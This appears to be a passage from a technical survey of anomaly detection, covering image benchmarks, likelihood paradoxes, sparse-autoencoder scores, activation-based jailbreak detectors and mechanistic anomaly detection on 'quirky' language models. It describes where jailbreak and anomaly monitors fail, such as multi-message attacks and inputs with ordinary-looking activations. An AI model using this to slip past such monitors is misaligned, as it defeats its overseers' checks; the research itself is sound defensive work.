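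*L* = (*ℓ*₁ + *ℓ*₂ + … + *ℓₘ*)/*m*, where *ℓᵢ* = (neighbours of example *i* from other classes)/*k*.

If a handwritten five has six fives, three threes and an eight as its ten nearest neighbours, its leakage is 0.4. With ten equally common classes, neighbours picked at random would give about 0.9.

The experiments used three datasets with ten classes each: Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10, and Imagenette (a subset of ImageNet). They measured distances both between raw pixels and in the latent space of a variational autoencoder. The anomaly scores were nearest-neighbour distance, isolation forest, and local outlier factor, which compares how densely the data surround an input with how densely they surround its neighbours. The results in the table are averages over the three scores.

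| Data | Leakage | AUROC below 0.5 | AUROC within 0.05 of 0.5 | Direction instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, pixels | 0.24 | 3% | 7% | 0.10 |
| Fashion-MNIST, latent | 0.23 | 23% | 23% | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10, pixels | 0.76 | 43% | 13% | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10, latent | 0.79 | 50% | 3% | 0.50 |
| Imagenette, pixels | 0.78 | 43% | 43% | 0.63 |
| Imagenette, latent | 0.84 | 50% | 33% | 0.63 |

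Ten classes and three scores give 30 rankings, so one reversed ranking is about 3% and 15 are 50%. Direction instability is 1 minus the share of all classes that are on the more common side of 0.5. Classes within 0.05 of 0.5 count toward the total but not toward either side. If five of the ten classes are clearly above 0.5, four are clearly below and one is within 0.05 of it, the instability is 1 − 5/10 = 0.5.

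Datasets with high leakage had many more reversed rankings, but leakage does not explain all the differences. On Fashion-MNIST, leakage was slightly lower in latent space than in pixels, yet reversals were far more common in latent space. The six leakage values cluster near 0.24 and 0.8, so the study provides little evidence about datasets in between.

Flipping the score, so that low values count as anomalous, fixes a reversed ranking only if one knows which anomaly to expect. Suppose the AUROC is 0.7 when cats are the anomaly and 0.3 when trucks are. Flipping the score raises the AUROC for trucks to 0.7 but lowers it for cats to 0.3.

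An example adapted from Li and colleagues shows that this can happen even when the density of the normal data is known exactly. Suppose normal inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and anomalies follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. The density falls with distance from 0, so the natural score is |*x*|, which has an AUROC of 0.855. Using *x* instead gives 0.921, because normal inputs near −2 no longer get high scores. But if the anomalies have mean −2, |*x*| still reaches 0.855 while *x* drops to 0.079. Which score works best depends on where the anomalies are, and we cannot learn that from the normal data alone.

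Ascárate and colleagues argue that a stronger detector does not settle the matter either, because it may do well on a particular split by relying on quirks of the dataset. They advise reporting leakage and direction instability along with the AUROC.

They did not test handwritten digits. Digits of the same class tend to lie close together even as raw pixels, so their leakage is probably closer to that of Fashion-MNIST than to that of CIFAR-10. Class-split tests with digits may therefore measure real separation when the score is a distance. They may not when the score is reconstruction error, because ones can be easy to copy, and so get low scores, even if they lie far from all other digits. An average over ten digits can hide this problem, so a digit test should report each digit separately. Good results on digits are also no reason to expect good results on photographs, where classes overlap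 much more.

### Why simple images can look normal

In some reversals, the anomalies are simpler than the normal data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found this in networks trained to estimate the probability density *p*(*x*). They measured density in bits per pixel value, where fewer bits mean a higher density. A network trained on Fashion-MNIST assigned 2.96 bits to new pictures of clothes but only 1.83 to handwritten digits. One trained on CIFAR-10 assigned 3.46 bits to new photographs, 2.39 to house numbers and 0.59 to images of a single colour. The effect did not occur when house numbers were the normal data and CIFAR-10 photographs were the anomalies.

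They attributed this to variance. Under a Gaussian density with mean 0 and variance 1, the log density of *x* is −*x*²/2 plus a constant. Averaged over data with mean 0 and variance *v*, it is −*v*/2 plus the same constant, so data with less variance get a higher average log density. House numbers have roughly the same mean colours as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less. As this explanation predicts, making photographs greyer raised their density.

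Newer evidence shows that variance alone does not explain the difference in density. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, added faint noise to the house numbers, which raised their variance only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262. The noise still pushed their density below that of the CIFAR-10 photographs.

Lu and colleagues also found that very different networks rank images in a similar order, from simple to complex. For four of them, the rank correlation between density and how well an image compresses as a JPEG file was between 0.58 and 0.90. They then trained networks on a single complex photograph. Two of three networks still ranked simple images as most probable, in nearly the same order as after training on all of CIFAR-10. The third mostly ranked images that resembled that photograph highest. The bias toward simple images therefore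 does not require simple images in the training data, but its cause is still unknown. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) reports the same bias in a newer type of image generator.

These networks never generate the simple images they rate so highly because a region can have a high density but a tiny total probability, as Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*. Suppose a network spreads 99.9% of its probability evenly over an interval of length 1 and the remaining 0.1% evenly over a separate interval of length 0.0001. The density is about 1 in the long interval and 10 in the short one, but only one sample in a thousand comes from the short one.

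Simple images vary in fewer directions, so they can occupy a tiny region. Kamkari and colleagues therefore also estimate the number of directions in which the data can vary around an input. They accept an input as normal only if both this number and the density are high.

Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, instead disturbs each input before measuring its density, and does so more strongly the less the input resembles stored normal examples. This corrects the ranking even when the network receives only meaningless noise in place of the image, so much of the improvement must come from the comparison with stored examples, not from the density of the image.

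In autoencoders, the formula for the error can cause a similar reversal. Yong, Pearce and Brintrup (2021), in *Bayesian Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on Fashion-MNIST and used handwritten digits as the anomalies. With squared error the AUROC was 0.978, but with cross-entropy, another common measure of error, it was 0.230. For a pixel *x* and its copy *x̂*, the cross-entropy is

−*x* log *x̂* − (1 − *x*) log(1 − *x̂*).

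A perfect copy of a black pixel (value 0) has an error of 0, but a perfect copy of a grey pixel (value 0.5) has an error of log 2 ≈ 0.69. Pictures of clothes contain many grey pixels, while pictures of digits are mostly black background, so clothes can get a higher error even when the network copies them better.

Squared error avoids this problem, but plain images can still get lower errors than detailed ones, as the astronomical images did in the test of RangeAD.

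### How many alarms are real

Even when a score ranks anomalies well, most flagged inputs may be normal if anomalies are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 inputs are anomalies, and a detector flags 95% of the anomalies and 5% of the normal inputs. It flags 95 anomalies and 4,995 normal inputs, so only 1.9% of the flagged inputs are anomalies.

An alarm still raises the chance that an input is an anomaly from 0.1% to 1.9%. But someone who checks the alarms by hand will look at more than 50 normal inputs for every anomaly. The table shows the effect of a lower false-positive rate if the detector still catches 95 anomalies, although in practice a detector with a stricter threshold usually misses more of them.

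| False-positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 999 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 49% |

Another option is to run a second detector on the flagged inputs. If it has the same two rates and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, about 90 anomalies and 250 normal inputs remain flagged, so 27% of the alarms are real. But the mistakes are rarely independent. For example, both detectors may wrongly flag a seven with a bar through its stem.

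The network can also be wrong on inputs that the detector doesn't flag. Suppose the network gives wrong answers on 1% of the normal inputs, or 999, and the detector flags these no more often than other normal inputs. The detector then flags about 50 of them. The 94,910 unflagged inputs include the remaining 949 or so, but only 5 anomalies.

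## The same scores on the activations of language models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters, and predicts the next one. Researchers apply both kinds of anomaly score to these models, usually to an activation vector inside the model rather than to the text.

That vector often comes from the residual stream, a list of numbers that the model keeps for each token (4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta). Each layer takes the list as input and adds its output to it.

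Normal data are also harder to define for language models. Anyone who trains an autoencoder on MNIST can look through all 60,000 normal images, but language models train on so much text that nobody can list what it contains or which kinds are missing. Researchers therefore choose a separate set of normal data, such as harmless prompts or chat logs, or train a small model on text they know well.

### Rare features and reconstruction error

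A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to copy the activation vectors of another network. Its middle layer is wider than its input, but a penalty during training keeps all but a few of the units there at zero for any given input. Researchers call these units features, and they hope that each one stands for something a person can recognise. For an activation vector *x*, the features *z* and the copy *x̂* are

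*z* = max(0, *Wx* + *b*) and *x̂* = *Dz*.

Training minimises ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + …), and a larger *λ* leaves fewer features active.

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, turn such an SAE into an anomaly detector. Their score is

*F*(*x*) = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖²/*s* + sum over all features of *zᵢ* log((1 − *pᵢ*)/*pᵢ*),

where *s* is the median reconstruction error on the SAE's training data and *pᵢ* is the share of training examples on which feature *i* is active. The first term is large if the SAE copies the vector badly, and the second is large if the copy needs features that are rarely active.

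Dividing by *s* is useful because SAEs make errors on ordinary activations too. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2025) calls the variance that SAEs leave unexplained "dark matter".

Suppose an SAE has three features:

| Feature | Share of training examples | log((1 − *p*)/*p*) | Activation, input A | Activation, input B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
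| 2 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 6.9 | 0 | 1 |

If input A has the median reconstruction error, its score is 1 + 0 + 2.2 = 3.2. If input B has twice the median error, its score is 2 + 0 + 2.2 + 6.9 = 11.1. Most of the difference comes from the third feature.

If every active feature has the value 1 and the features switch on independently of each other, the second term equals, up to a constant, the negative log probability of the on-off pattern. In practice the activations have different strengths, so a rare feature with an activation of 0.1 adds only 0.69. A feature that is active on more than half of the training examples lowers the score. Because the formula treats the features separately, it can also miss an unusual combination of common features.

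### Stories with typos

To test the score, Suresh and colleagues needed a language model and text that they could be sure was unfamiliar to it. They trained a small version of GPT-2, with 25 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that were written by GPT-4 and should contain no typos. Each character was a separate token, so a typo could not change how the model split up a word. They then trained SAEs on the model's activations for the same stories.

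Next, they added typos to new stories, at most one per word, by swapping two neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with one nearby on the keyboard, or changing capital letters. The number of active features rose almost in proportion to the number of typos. When every word had one, the SAE for layer 6 used nearly 30% more features than on the clean text.

The average score was 528 for clean stories and 569 for the same stories with typos in half the words. Modern poetry without typos averaged 558 and Shakespeare 600, so the score measures unfamiliarity but does not identify its cause.

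The table compares the AUROC for telling clean stories from ones with typos. Entropy is a measure of how uncertain the model is.

| Score | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| SAE score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

The SAE score did best, but its lead over the Mahalanobis distance was small when most words had typos. With 20% typos, it ranked almost one pair in five wrongly.

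Suresh and colleagues then tested Llama 3.1 8B, using an existing SAE with 65,536 features for layer 19 of 32. The stories' average score was 772 without typos and 859 with typos in 80% of the words. The scores overlapped more than in the small model, probably because Llama's training data contained many typos.

Typos also made Llama worse at answering questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, its accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% when 5% of the words in the questions had typos. On a version of the exam designed to exclude questions from the training data, accuracy fell from 53.7% to 46.3% with typos in 75% of the words, while the number of active features rose by about 10%. These results show that typos lower accuracy and increase the number of active features, but they don't show that the additional features cause the wrong answers.

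The SAE for Llama was trained on a million chat conversations, not on Llama's own training data. A feature that is rare in those chats may be common in that data, so a high score may only mean that the input does not resemble a chat.

### Jailbreaks that work and jailbreaks that fail

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model carry out a request it was trained to refuse. Suresh and colleagues gave Llama 9,938 jailbreak prompts and had another language model judge the answers. Llama complied with 4,571 of the prompts and refused the other 5,367.

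They compared the features that were active on the last token of each prompt. Among the 100 features most correlated with success, an average of 10.2 were active on successful jailbreaks and 5.3 on failed ones. That gap is partly a result of choosing features that correlate with success. However, successful jailbreaks also activated more features overall. A detector using only the number of additional features classified about two thirds of each group correctly, where guessing would get half right.

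This experiment does not show that the score can detect jailbreaks among ordinary requests, as a company would need it to do when screening its users' messages. Both groups consisted of jailbreaks, and Suresh and colleagues say they did not aim to compare them with harmless prompts.

They also trained small additions to Llama that moved its features on successful jailbreaks towards their average values on failed ones. On 1,988 other jailbreak prompts, the success rate fell from 46% to 7%, while accuracy on MMLU hardly changed. This is a useful defence, but weak evidence that jailbreaks work because they are anomalies, since making a model's activations more like those that precede a refusal should lead to more refusals whether or not that is true.

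A similar experiment with speech transcripts raises the same doubt. Suresh and colleagues trained Llama to make its features on error-filled transcripts resemble those on the clean text. The share of questions it answered exactly right rose from 49.5% to 58.3% on the error-filled transcripts, but it also rose from 60.0% to 67.9% on the clean text. Much of the improvement therefore did not come from correcting unusual activations.

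Suresh and colleagues call the additional features "spurious concepts" that distract the model. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues think current SAEs are far from capturing a model's true concepts, and are unsure whether such concepts exist. The score does not depend on whether SAEs capture true concepts. SAEs trained from different random starting weights learn different features, but Suresh and colleagues found that scores from such SAEs gave nearly identical results. The explanation that certain concepts distract the model is less secure, because it assumes the features correspond to something the model uses.

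### Anomalies missing from the SAE's training data

An SAE's reconstruction error can reveal an anomaly even when the SAE has no feature for it. Training only on normal data does not push an SAE to learn features for things that never occur in that data, but a missing feature can cause a large reconstruction error. Suppose an SAE has features for the first two coordinates of an activation vector, and the third is always 0 on normal data. If an anomaly produces the vector (1, 0, 2), the SAE reconstructs it as (1, 0, 0), with a squared error of 4.

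An ordinary autoencoder with a bottleneck could detect the same anomaly and might be easier to train. It discards whatever does not fit into a few numbers, while a sparse autoencoder discards whatever it cannot build from a few features, so which one detects better depends on the anomaly. Suresh and colleagues compared their score with entropy and the Mahalanobis distance, but not with an ordinary autoencoder, so it is unclear how much sparsity helped.

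An anomaly is harder to detect if the SAE can reconstruct it from familiar features. Suppose two features are each active on half of the normal inputs, but never on the same one. An input that activates both can have a reconstruction error of 0, and the penalty for rare features is also 0, because log(0.5/0.5) = 0. To detect this input, a detector has to record which features normally occur together.

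Another option is to train the SAE on a mixture of verified normal data and unverified data that may contain anomalies. The SAE can then learn a feature for the anomaly, and a feature that is active only on unverified data is a warning sign. However, a single anomaly among millions of inputs is unlikely to get its own feature.

Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the whole pattern of features to detect unusual images. They train SAEs on several layers of an image classifier and store the average feature vector of each class. For a new image, they compute the cosine similarity between its feature vector and the average for the predicted class, then take the mean over the layers. A low value indicates an anomaly.

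In the example with two features, if each feature belongs to a different class, the class averages are (1, 0) and (0, 1). An input with features (1, 1) has a cosine of 0.71 with either average, compared with 1 for normal inputs. If both features belong to the same class, the average is (0.5, 0.5). The input (1, 1) has a cosine of 1 with this average, so it looks more typical than the normal inputs, which have a cosine of 0.71.

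Their SAEs keep a fixed number of features active for every input, so the number of active features could not serve as an anomaly score. The method also uses only the encoder, not the reconstruction error. With ImageNet as the normal data and eight collections of images from other classes or sources as anomalies, its average AUROC on a transformer was 0.924, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven other methods. On a convolutional network, the lead was smaller, at 0.896 to 0.893.

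Part of the gain comes from using several layers. Corrupted images were easier to detect in earlier layers than in the last one. Detection by nearest-neighbour distance also improved with several layers, even without an SAE. It is not obvious how to use the method for language models, because there is no predicted class to determine which average a prompt should resemble.

### Detectors fitted to harmless prompts

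Many jailbreak detectors learn from examples of attacks, so they may miss new kinds of attack. A detector that learns only what harmless prompts look like would avoid this problem, as long as attacks produce unusual activations.

Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, built such a detector for models that accept both images and text. It has two parts:

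1. For each layer, a linear classifier estimates from the activations how likely it is that the model treats the input as unsafe. The detector keeps the layers where this classifier is at least 90% accurate.
2. An autoencoder learns to copy the list of these probabilities for safe inputs. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error.

Suppose an attack's probabilities in four layers are 0.1, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, and the autoencoder reconstructs them as 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The summed squared error is 0.51. Liang and colleagues found that these probabilities are typically lower for an attack than for the same request asked openly, but still higher than for a safe input.

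The autoencoder was trained on 320 safe inputs and tested on five kinds of attack. The table gives the average AUROC for two collections of safe test inputs. HiddenDetect also uses the model's activations, while GradSafe uses gradients, which describe how the model's output would change if its weights changed.

| Model | Safe test inputs | Liang and colleagues | HiddenDetect | GradSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
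| LLaVA | SEED-Bench | over 0.999 | 0.867 | 0.730 |
| LLaVA | MM-Vet v2 | 0.980 | 0.807 | 0.608 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | SEED-Bench | over 0.999 | 0.676 | 0.953 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | MM-Vet v2 | 0.982 | 0.816 | 0.940 |
| CogVLM | SEED-Bench | over 0.999 | 0.941 | 0.755 |
| CogVLM | MM-Vet v2 | 0.968 | 0.820 | 0.637 |

The autoencoder learned only from safe inputs, but the layer classifiers learned from 100 pairs of safe and unsafe inputs, with no jailbreaks among them. The result depended on these classifiers. When Liang and colleagues gave the autoencoder raw activations instead, the average AUROC for the three models ranged from 0.151 to 0.483, so it usually reconstructed attacks better than safe inputs.

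The autoencoder also contributed. Liang and colleagues tried a simple activation constraint as well, which flagged an input if the probability in any layer exceeded its maximum on 80 safe inputs. Its AUROC was between 0.710 and 0.879. Some of the gap between the constraint and the autoencoder may arise because a yes-or-no rule cannot rank inputs.

The errors on safe inputs differed greatly between test collections. For LLaVA, the average reconstruction error was 0.01 on SEED-Bench and 0.11 on MM-Vet v2, compared with 0.48 to 0.90 for the five kinds of attack. The AUROC stayed high because most attacks had larger errors than the safe inputs. But Liang and colleagues used a third collection of safe inputs to choose LLaVA's threshold, which was 0.075. The average error on MM-Vet v2 is above that, so the detector would probably raise many false alarms on this collection.

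Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, proposes a simpler detector called LatentBiopsy, which needs no harmful examples to fit its score. It uses the activations on the last token of 200 safe prompts:

1. Use PCA to find the direction *c*, of length 1, in which these activations vary most.
2. For each prompt with activation vector *x*, compute the angle *θ* between *x* and *c*, where cos *θ* = (*x* · *c*)/‖*x*‖.
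3. Fit a Gaussian distribution to the angles of the safe prompts.
4. Score a new prompt by its negative log density under this distribution, which rises with the distance of its angle from the mean.

If *c* is (1, 0), the vector (3, 4) has a cosine of 3/5 with *c* and an angle of 53 degrees. As with the normalised Mahalanobis distance, the length of the vector does not affect the score.

Llorente-Saguer tested LatentBiopsy on two families of small models, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen2.5-0.5B. Each family had a version without safety training, a version trained to follow instructions, and an "abliterated" version, from which someone had removed the direction in the activations that leads the model to refuse. The test used 520 harmful prompts from the AdvBench collection and 520 new safe prompts. The AUROC ranged from 0.937 to 0.964 across the six models.

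The abliterated models did about as well as the instruction-trained ones, with differences of at most 0.005. Harmful and safe requests can therefore still produce distinguishable activations in a model that no longer refuses the harmful ones.

The cosine distance to the mean activation, a simpler score than the angle to *c*, had a lower AUROC in four models, by up to 0.050, but a slightly higher one in the other two. Adding further PCA directions lowered the AUROC by 0.033 to 0.063.

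In the version of Qwen3.5 without safety training, safe prompts had an average angle of 67 degrees and harmful ones 104. In Qwen2.5 the order was reversed, with 104 degrees for safe prompts and 78 for harmful ones. Llorente-Saguer treats this reversal as an open question about the two families. It may have a trivial cause, because PCA does not determine the sign of *c*. Replacing *c* with −*c* changes every angle *θ* to 180° − *θ* but leaves the anomaly score unchanged. The angles in Qwen3.5 would then be 113 degrees for safe prompts and 76 for harmful ones, close to those in Qwen2.5.

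The harmful prompts had similar angles, with a standard deviation of 2 to 3 degrees, compared with 10 to 16 for safe prompts. Llorente-Saguer suspects this is because the prompts in AdvBench share a narrow range of wordings. If so, LatentBiopsy may be detecting a style of writing as much as harmful intent.

A second test had the same weakness. LatentBiopsy perfectly separated the AdvBench prompts from 250 harmless but aggressively worded prompts from the XSTest collection. This test was supposed to be hard, yet the AUROC was higher than with ordinary safe prompts. XSTest also has 200 harmful prompts, and using those instead of AdvBench would have reduced differences in style.

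Llorente-Saguer also used the harmful test prompts to choose the best layer, which slightly inflates the results. The test did not include adversaries, who can try to produce activations that look ordinary.

### Harmless prompts of an unfamiliar kind

The main objection to these detectors is that a prompt can be unfamiliar without being harmful. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) demonstrates this problem in JailDAM, an earlier detector that trains an autoencoder on harmless images and questions. JailDAM takes its inputs from CLIP, a separate network that represents images and text as vectors, and not from the activations of the model it protects.

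When all the harmless test inputs came from the same collection as the training data, JailDAM detected attacks with an AUROC of 0.913. The researchers then added two unfamiliar kinds of harmless input, questions about medical images and instructions without an image. The AUROC fell to 0.706. The average reconstruction errors show why:

| Input | Average error |
|---|---|
| Harmless, familiar kind | 0.099 |
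| Harmless, medical images | 0.166 |
| Attacks | 0.158 |

On average, JailDAM copied the medical questions slightly less accurately than it copied the attacks. A threshold low enough to catch most attacks would therefore also block most of these medical questions. The instructions without an image had smaller errors, so not every unfamiliar input causes this problem.

The share of alarms that were real fell from 95% to 57%. Part of this fall comes from the larger number of harmless inputs, which does not affect the AUROC. The lower AUROC is therefore better evidence that the scores overlap.

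The study also shows how easy the usual tests can be. The researchers fitted a Mahalanobis distance to LLaVA's activations on 414 harmless inputs from one collection and used the rest of that collection as the harmless test inputs. The AUROC was 0.994, higher than for JailDAM and several more complicated detectors. But the harmless inputs and the attacks came from different collections and formed clearly separate groups in the activations, so such a test cannot show whether a detector responds to harm or just to the source of the data. The same applies to LatentBiopsy, whose safe test prompts came from the same collection as the 200 it was fitted to.

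The medical test used CLIP, so it does not directly measure how the protected model's own activations respond to unfamiliar harmless inputs. But Liang and colleagues' results differ tenfold between two collections of safe inputs, which suggests that detectors using the protected model's activations can have the same problem.

### Comparing with harmful examples

The study's remedy is to measure how close an input is to harmful examples as well as to harmless ones. One version of the score is

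(distance to the *k*-th nearest harmless example) − (distance to the *k*-th nearest harmful example),

with *k* = 50. Another version uses Mahalanobis distances to the nearest harmless and the nearest harmful collection. In both, a higher score means that the input is more likely to be an attack. Suppose four inputs have these distances:

| Input | To harmless examples | To harmful examples | Difference |
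|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar question | 2 | 10 | −8 |
| Medical question | 9 | 12 | −3 |
| Familiar kind of attack | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| New kind of attack | 8 | 11 | −3 |

On its own, the distance to harmless examples ranks the medical question as the most suspicious of the four. The difference ranks the familiar kind of attack highest, and a threshold of 0 separates it from both questions. But the new kind of attack now gets the same score as the medical question, so it passes.

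In theory, the difference approximates the log of *p*(*x* | harmful)/*p*(*x* | harmless). Ranking inputs by this ratio is optimal if the harmful examples represent the attacks that will occur. An unfamiliar harmless input is improbable under both distributions, so the two small probabilities can largely cancel in the ratio.

The researchers tested the idea on harder inputs. None of the harmless datasets in the test had appeared in training, and the attacks included types absent from the training data. JailDAM had an AUROC of 0.789. Adding a second autoencoder, trained on harmful inputs, and using the difference between the two reconstruction errors as the score raised the AUROC to 0.915.

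False alarms remained a problem despite this improvement. At the thresholds used in the test, the share of attacks detected rose from 71% to 93%, but the share of harmless inputs flagged fell only from 27% to 24%.

The two distance scores did better with the protected models' own activations. The table gives the results for one layer of each model, averaged over 20 runs.

| Model | Mahalanobis: AUROC | Mahalanobis: false alarms | *k*-th neighbour: AUROC | *k*-th neighbour: false alarms |
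|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.986 | 15% | 0.977 | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.981 | 24% | 0.961 | 19% |
| InternVL3 | 0.962 | 17% | 0.926 | 16% |

A small network first reduces each activation vector to 256 numbers, and the scores are computed from these. The network is trained with the harmful examples to move harmless and harmful inputs apart, so part of the advantage over the two autoencoders may come from this extra training. The false-alarm rates are also too high for a service in which nearly all requests are harmless. A stricter threshold would lower them but miss more attacks.

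This approach requires someone to collect harmful examples, and the detector may miss attacks that do not resemble them. In the study, both distance scores failed to detect attacks spread over several messages, each of which seems harmless on its own, when the training data contained no examples of such attacks. With five to ten examples, detection improved sharply, without much loss on the other test inputs.

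The detector can thus adapt quickly, but only after someone has noticed the new attack. A detector fitted only to harmless prompts does not need examples of attacks, but it can still miss an attack whose activations resemble those of an ordinary conversation.

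## Detecting an unusual cause behind an ordinary output

A model can give a familiar output for an unfamiliar reason. Mechanistic anomaly detection is the attempt to flag such cases by looking inside the model. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, proposed it in 2022. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* explains it with a thought experiment. ("ELK" stands for eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to report what it has worked out internally.)

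Suppose a model predicts what the cameras guarding a diamond in a vault will show over the next hour. In every training example where the cameras show the diamond, it is really there, so the normal reason for predicting an image of a diamond is that a diamond stays in place and reflects light. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two video frames, or tampers with the cameras, the model correctly predicts that the cameras will still show a diamond. The output is the same as usual, but the reason for it is now the fake or the tampering.

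Detecting an unusual cause differs from flagging unusual inputs. ARC points out that a model may process an innocent-looking input abnormally and an outlier normally. A snowstorm outside the vault may be unlike anything in the training data, but if the diamond appears on camera because it is there, nothing is wrong. The theft, however, may be just one step in a long and otherwise ordinary list of events.

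A character in a language model's story may answer a question wrongly because the model lacks the answer, or because the model has the answer but is writing a character who doesn't. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* (Jenner et al.) describes the general detection task. A detector gets a set of trusted inputs, which serve as the normal data because the model's behaviour on them is assumed to be normal, and must classify untrusted inputs as normal or anomalous.

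### From reasons to activations

The argument for using activations is:

1. On the normal data, the model produces a certain output in one way.
2. On a new input, it produces the same output in another way.
3. The second way involves different calculations, so some activations differ.
4. Therefore, a score fitted to the activations on normal data will be high for the new input.

Activations vary even between ordinary inputs, so a detector can pick up an unusual cause only if the cause's effect on activations is large compared with this variation.

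Suppose a layer has 100 independent activations, each with variance 1, and the unusual cause shifts one of them by a fixed amount. The table compares how well the Mahalanobis distance over all 100 activations detects the shift with how well a detector that uses only the shifted activation does. Separation is the squared distance between the two group means, divided by the total variance of the two groups combined, assuming the groups are the same size.

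| Shift | Separation | AUROC, all 100 activations | AUROC, shifted activation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.87 | over 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.80 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |

With a shift of 5, the activations contain nearly all the information needed to detect the unusual cause. The distance still misranks 13% of pairs because it adds up the ordinary variation of 99 activations unrelated to the cause. Someone who has only normal data can't know which activation to watch.

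There may also be no separate mechanism to find. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives the example of a model that is a huge table of stored answers and produces both honest and deceptive answers by looking them up. Language models are not lookup tables, but the example shows that the argument depends on how a model works internally.

### Models that answer differently for Alice and Bob

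To test a detector, researchers need a model known to have two ways of answering. In 2023, the research group EleutherAI trained "quirky" language models for this purpose. These models answer as accurately as they can when a question mentions Alice, but follow a fixed, unreliable rule when it mentions Bob.

Suppose Bob's rule for addition checks only the last digit. Asked whether 34 + 29 = 63, the model answers yes for both Alice and Bob, but for different reasons. Asked whether 34 + 29 = 73, it answers no for Alice and yes for Bob. The first question is closer to the diamond example, because you can't tell from the output which method the model used.

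Early detectors reached an average AUROC of 0.95 on these models. However, every normal prompt contained the name Alice, so a detector only had to respond to its absence. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, therefore used 16 names that the model treats like Alice and 16 that it treats like Bob. They fitted the detectors to the easiest quarter of the questions, using four of the Alice-like names, and tested them on the hardest quarter, using twelve other names of each kind. A new name or a harder question was no longer a sign of an anomaly, which made detection harder on most tasks, often much harder.

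The researchers trained two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on questions about city populations, science, arithmetic and other subjects. Their detectors used either activations or attribution patching, which estimates how much each part of the model contributes to an answer.

Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. To measure a head's contribution, one could replace its activations with their average and see how much the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" changes. Doing this separately for every head is slow. Attribution patching approximates the change with a gradient, which describes how the preference responds to a tiny change in each activation:

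effect ≈ (*ā* − *a*) · *g*,

where *a* is the head's activation vector, *ā* its average and *g* the gradient. If *a* is (2, 1), *ā* is (1, 1) and *g* is (0.5, −1), the estimated effect is −1 · 0.5 + 0 · (−1) = −0.5. The head was therefore pushing the model towards "Yes". The effects of all the heads in a layer form a new vector, which a detector can score like any other. Two inputs with similar activations might still get their answers from different heads, and this vector could reveal it.

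The scoring rules included the Mahalanobis distance, the local outlier factor, and the number of SAE features that were active on the input but never on the normal data.

### Results by task

The table gives the AUROC for telling Bob-like prompts from Alice-like ones. "Average" and "best" refer to detectors that score one input at a time. "Batch" refers to a detector that also uses the other test inputs.

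| Task | Mistral: average | Mistral: best | Mistral: batch | Llama: average | Llama: best | Llama: batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.494 | 0.581 | 0.538 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.804 | 0.952 | 1.000 | 0.524 | 0.583 | 0.622 |
| Inference between sentences | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.814 | 0.529 | 0.558 | 0.571 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.975 | 0.528 | 0.741 | 0.789 |
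| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.642 | 0.637 | 0.415 | 0.572 | 0.386 |
| Arithmetic (five tasks) | 0.86–0.96 | 0.98–1.00 | 1.00 (four tasks) | 0.89–0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For each arithmetic task, at least one detector was nearly perfect in both models. On the other tasks, the results ranged from nearly perfect to worse than guessing, and no single detector worked across all models and tasks. The "best" columns overstate how well the detectors would work in practice, because a user without labelled anomalies couldn't know which one to choose.

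Some of the failures occurred because there was little to detect. On three of the tasks (hemispheres, inference and science questions), Llama hadn't really learned to answer the hard questions differently for the two kinds of name. In the science questions, the right answer was also "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, so even the normal test inputs looked unfamiliar.

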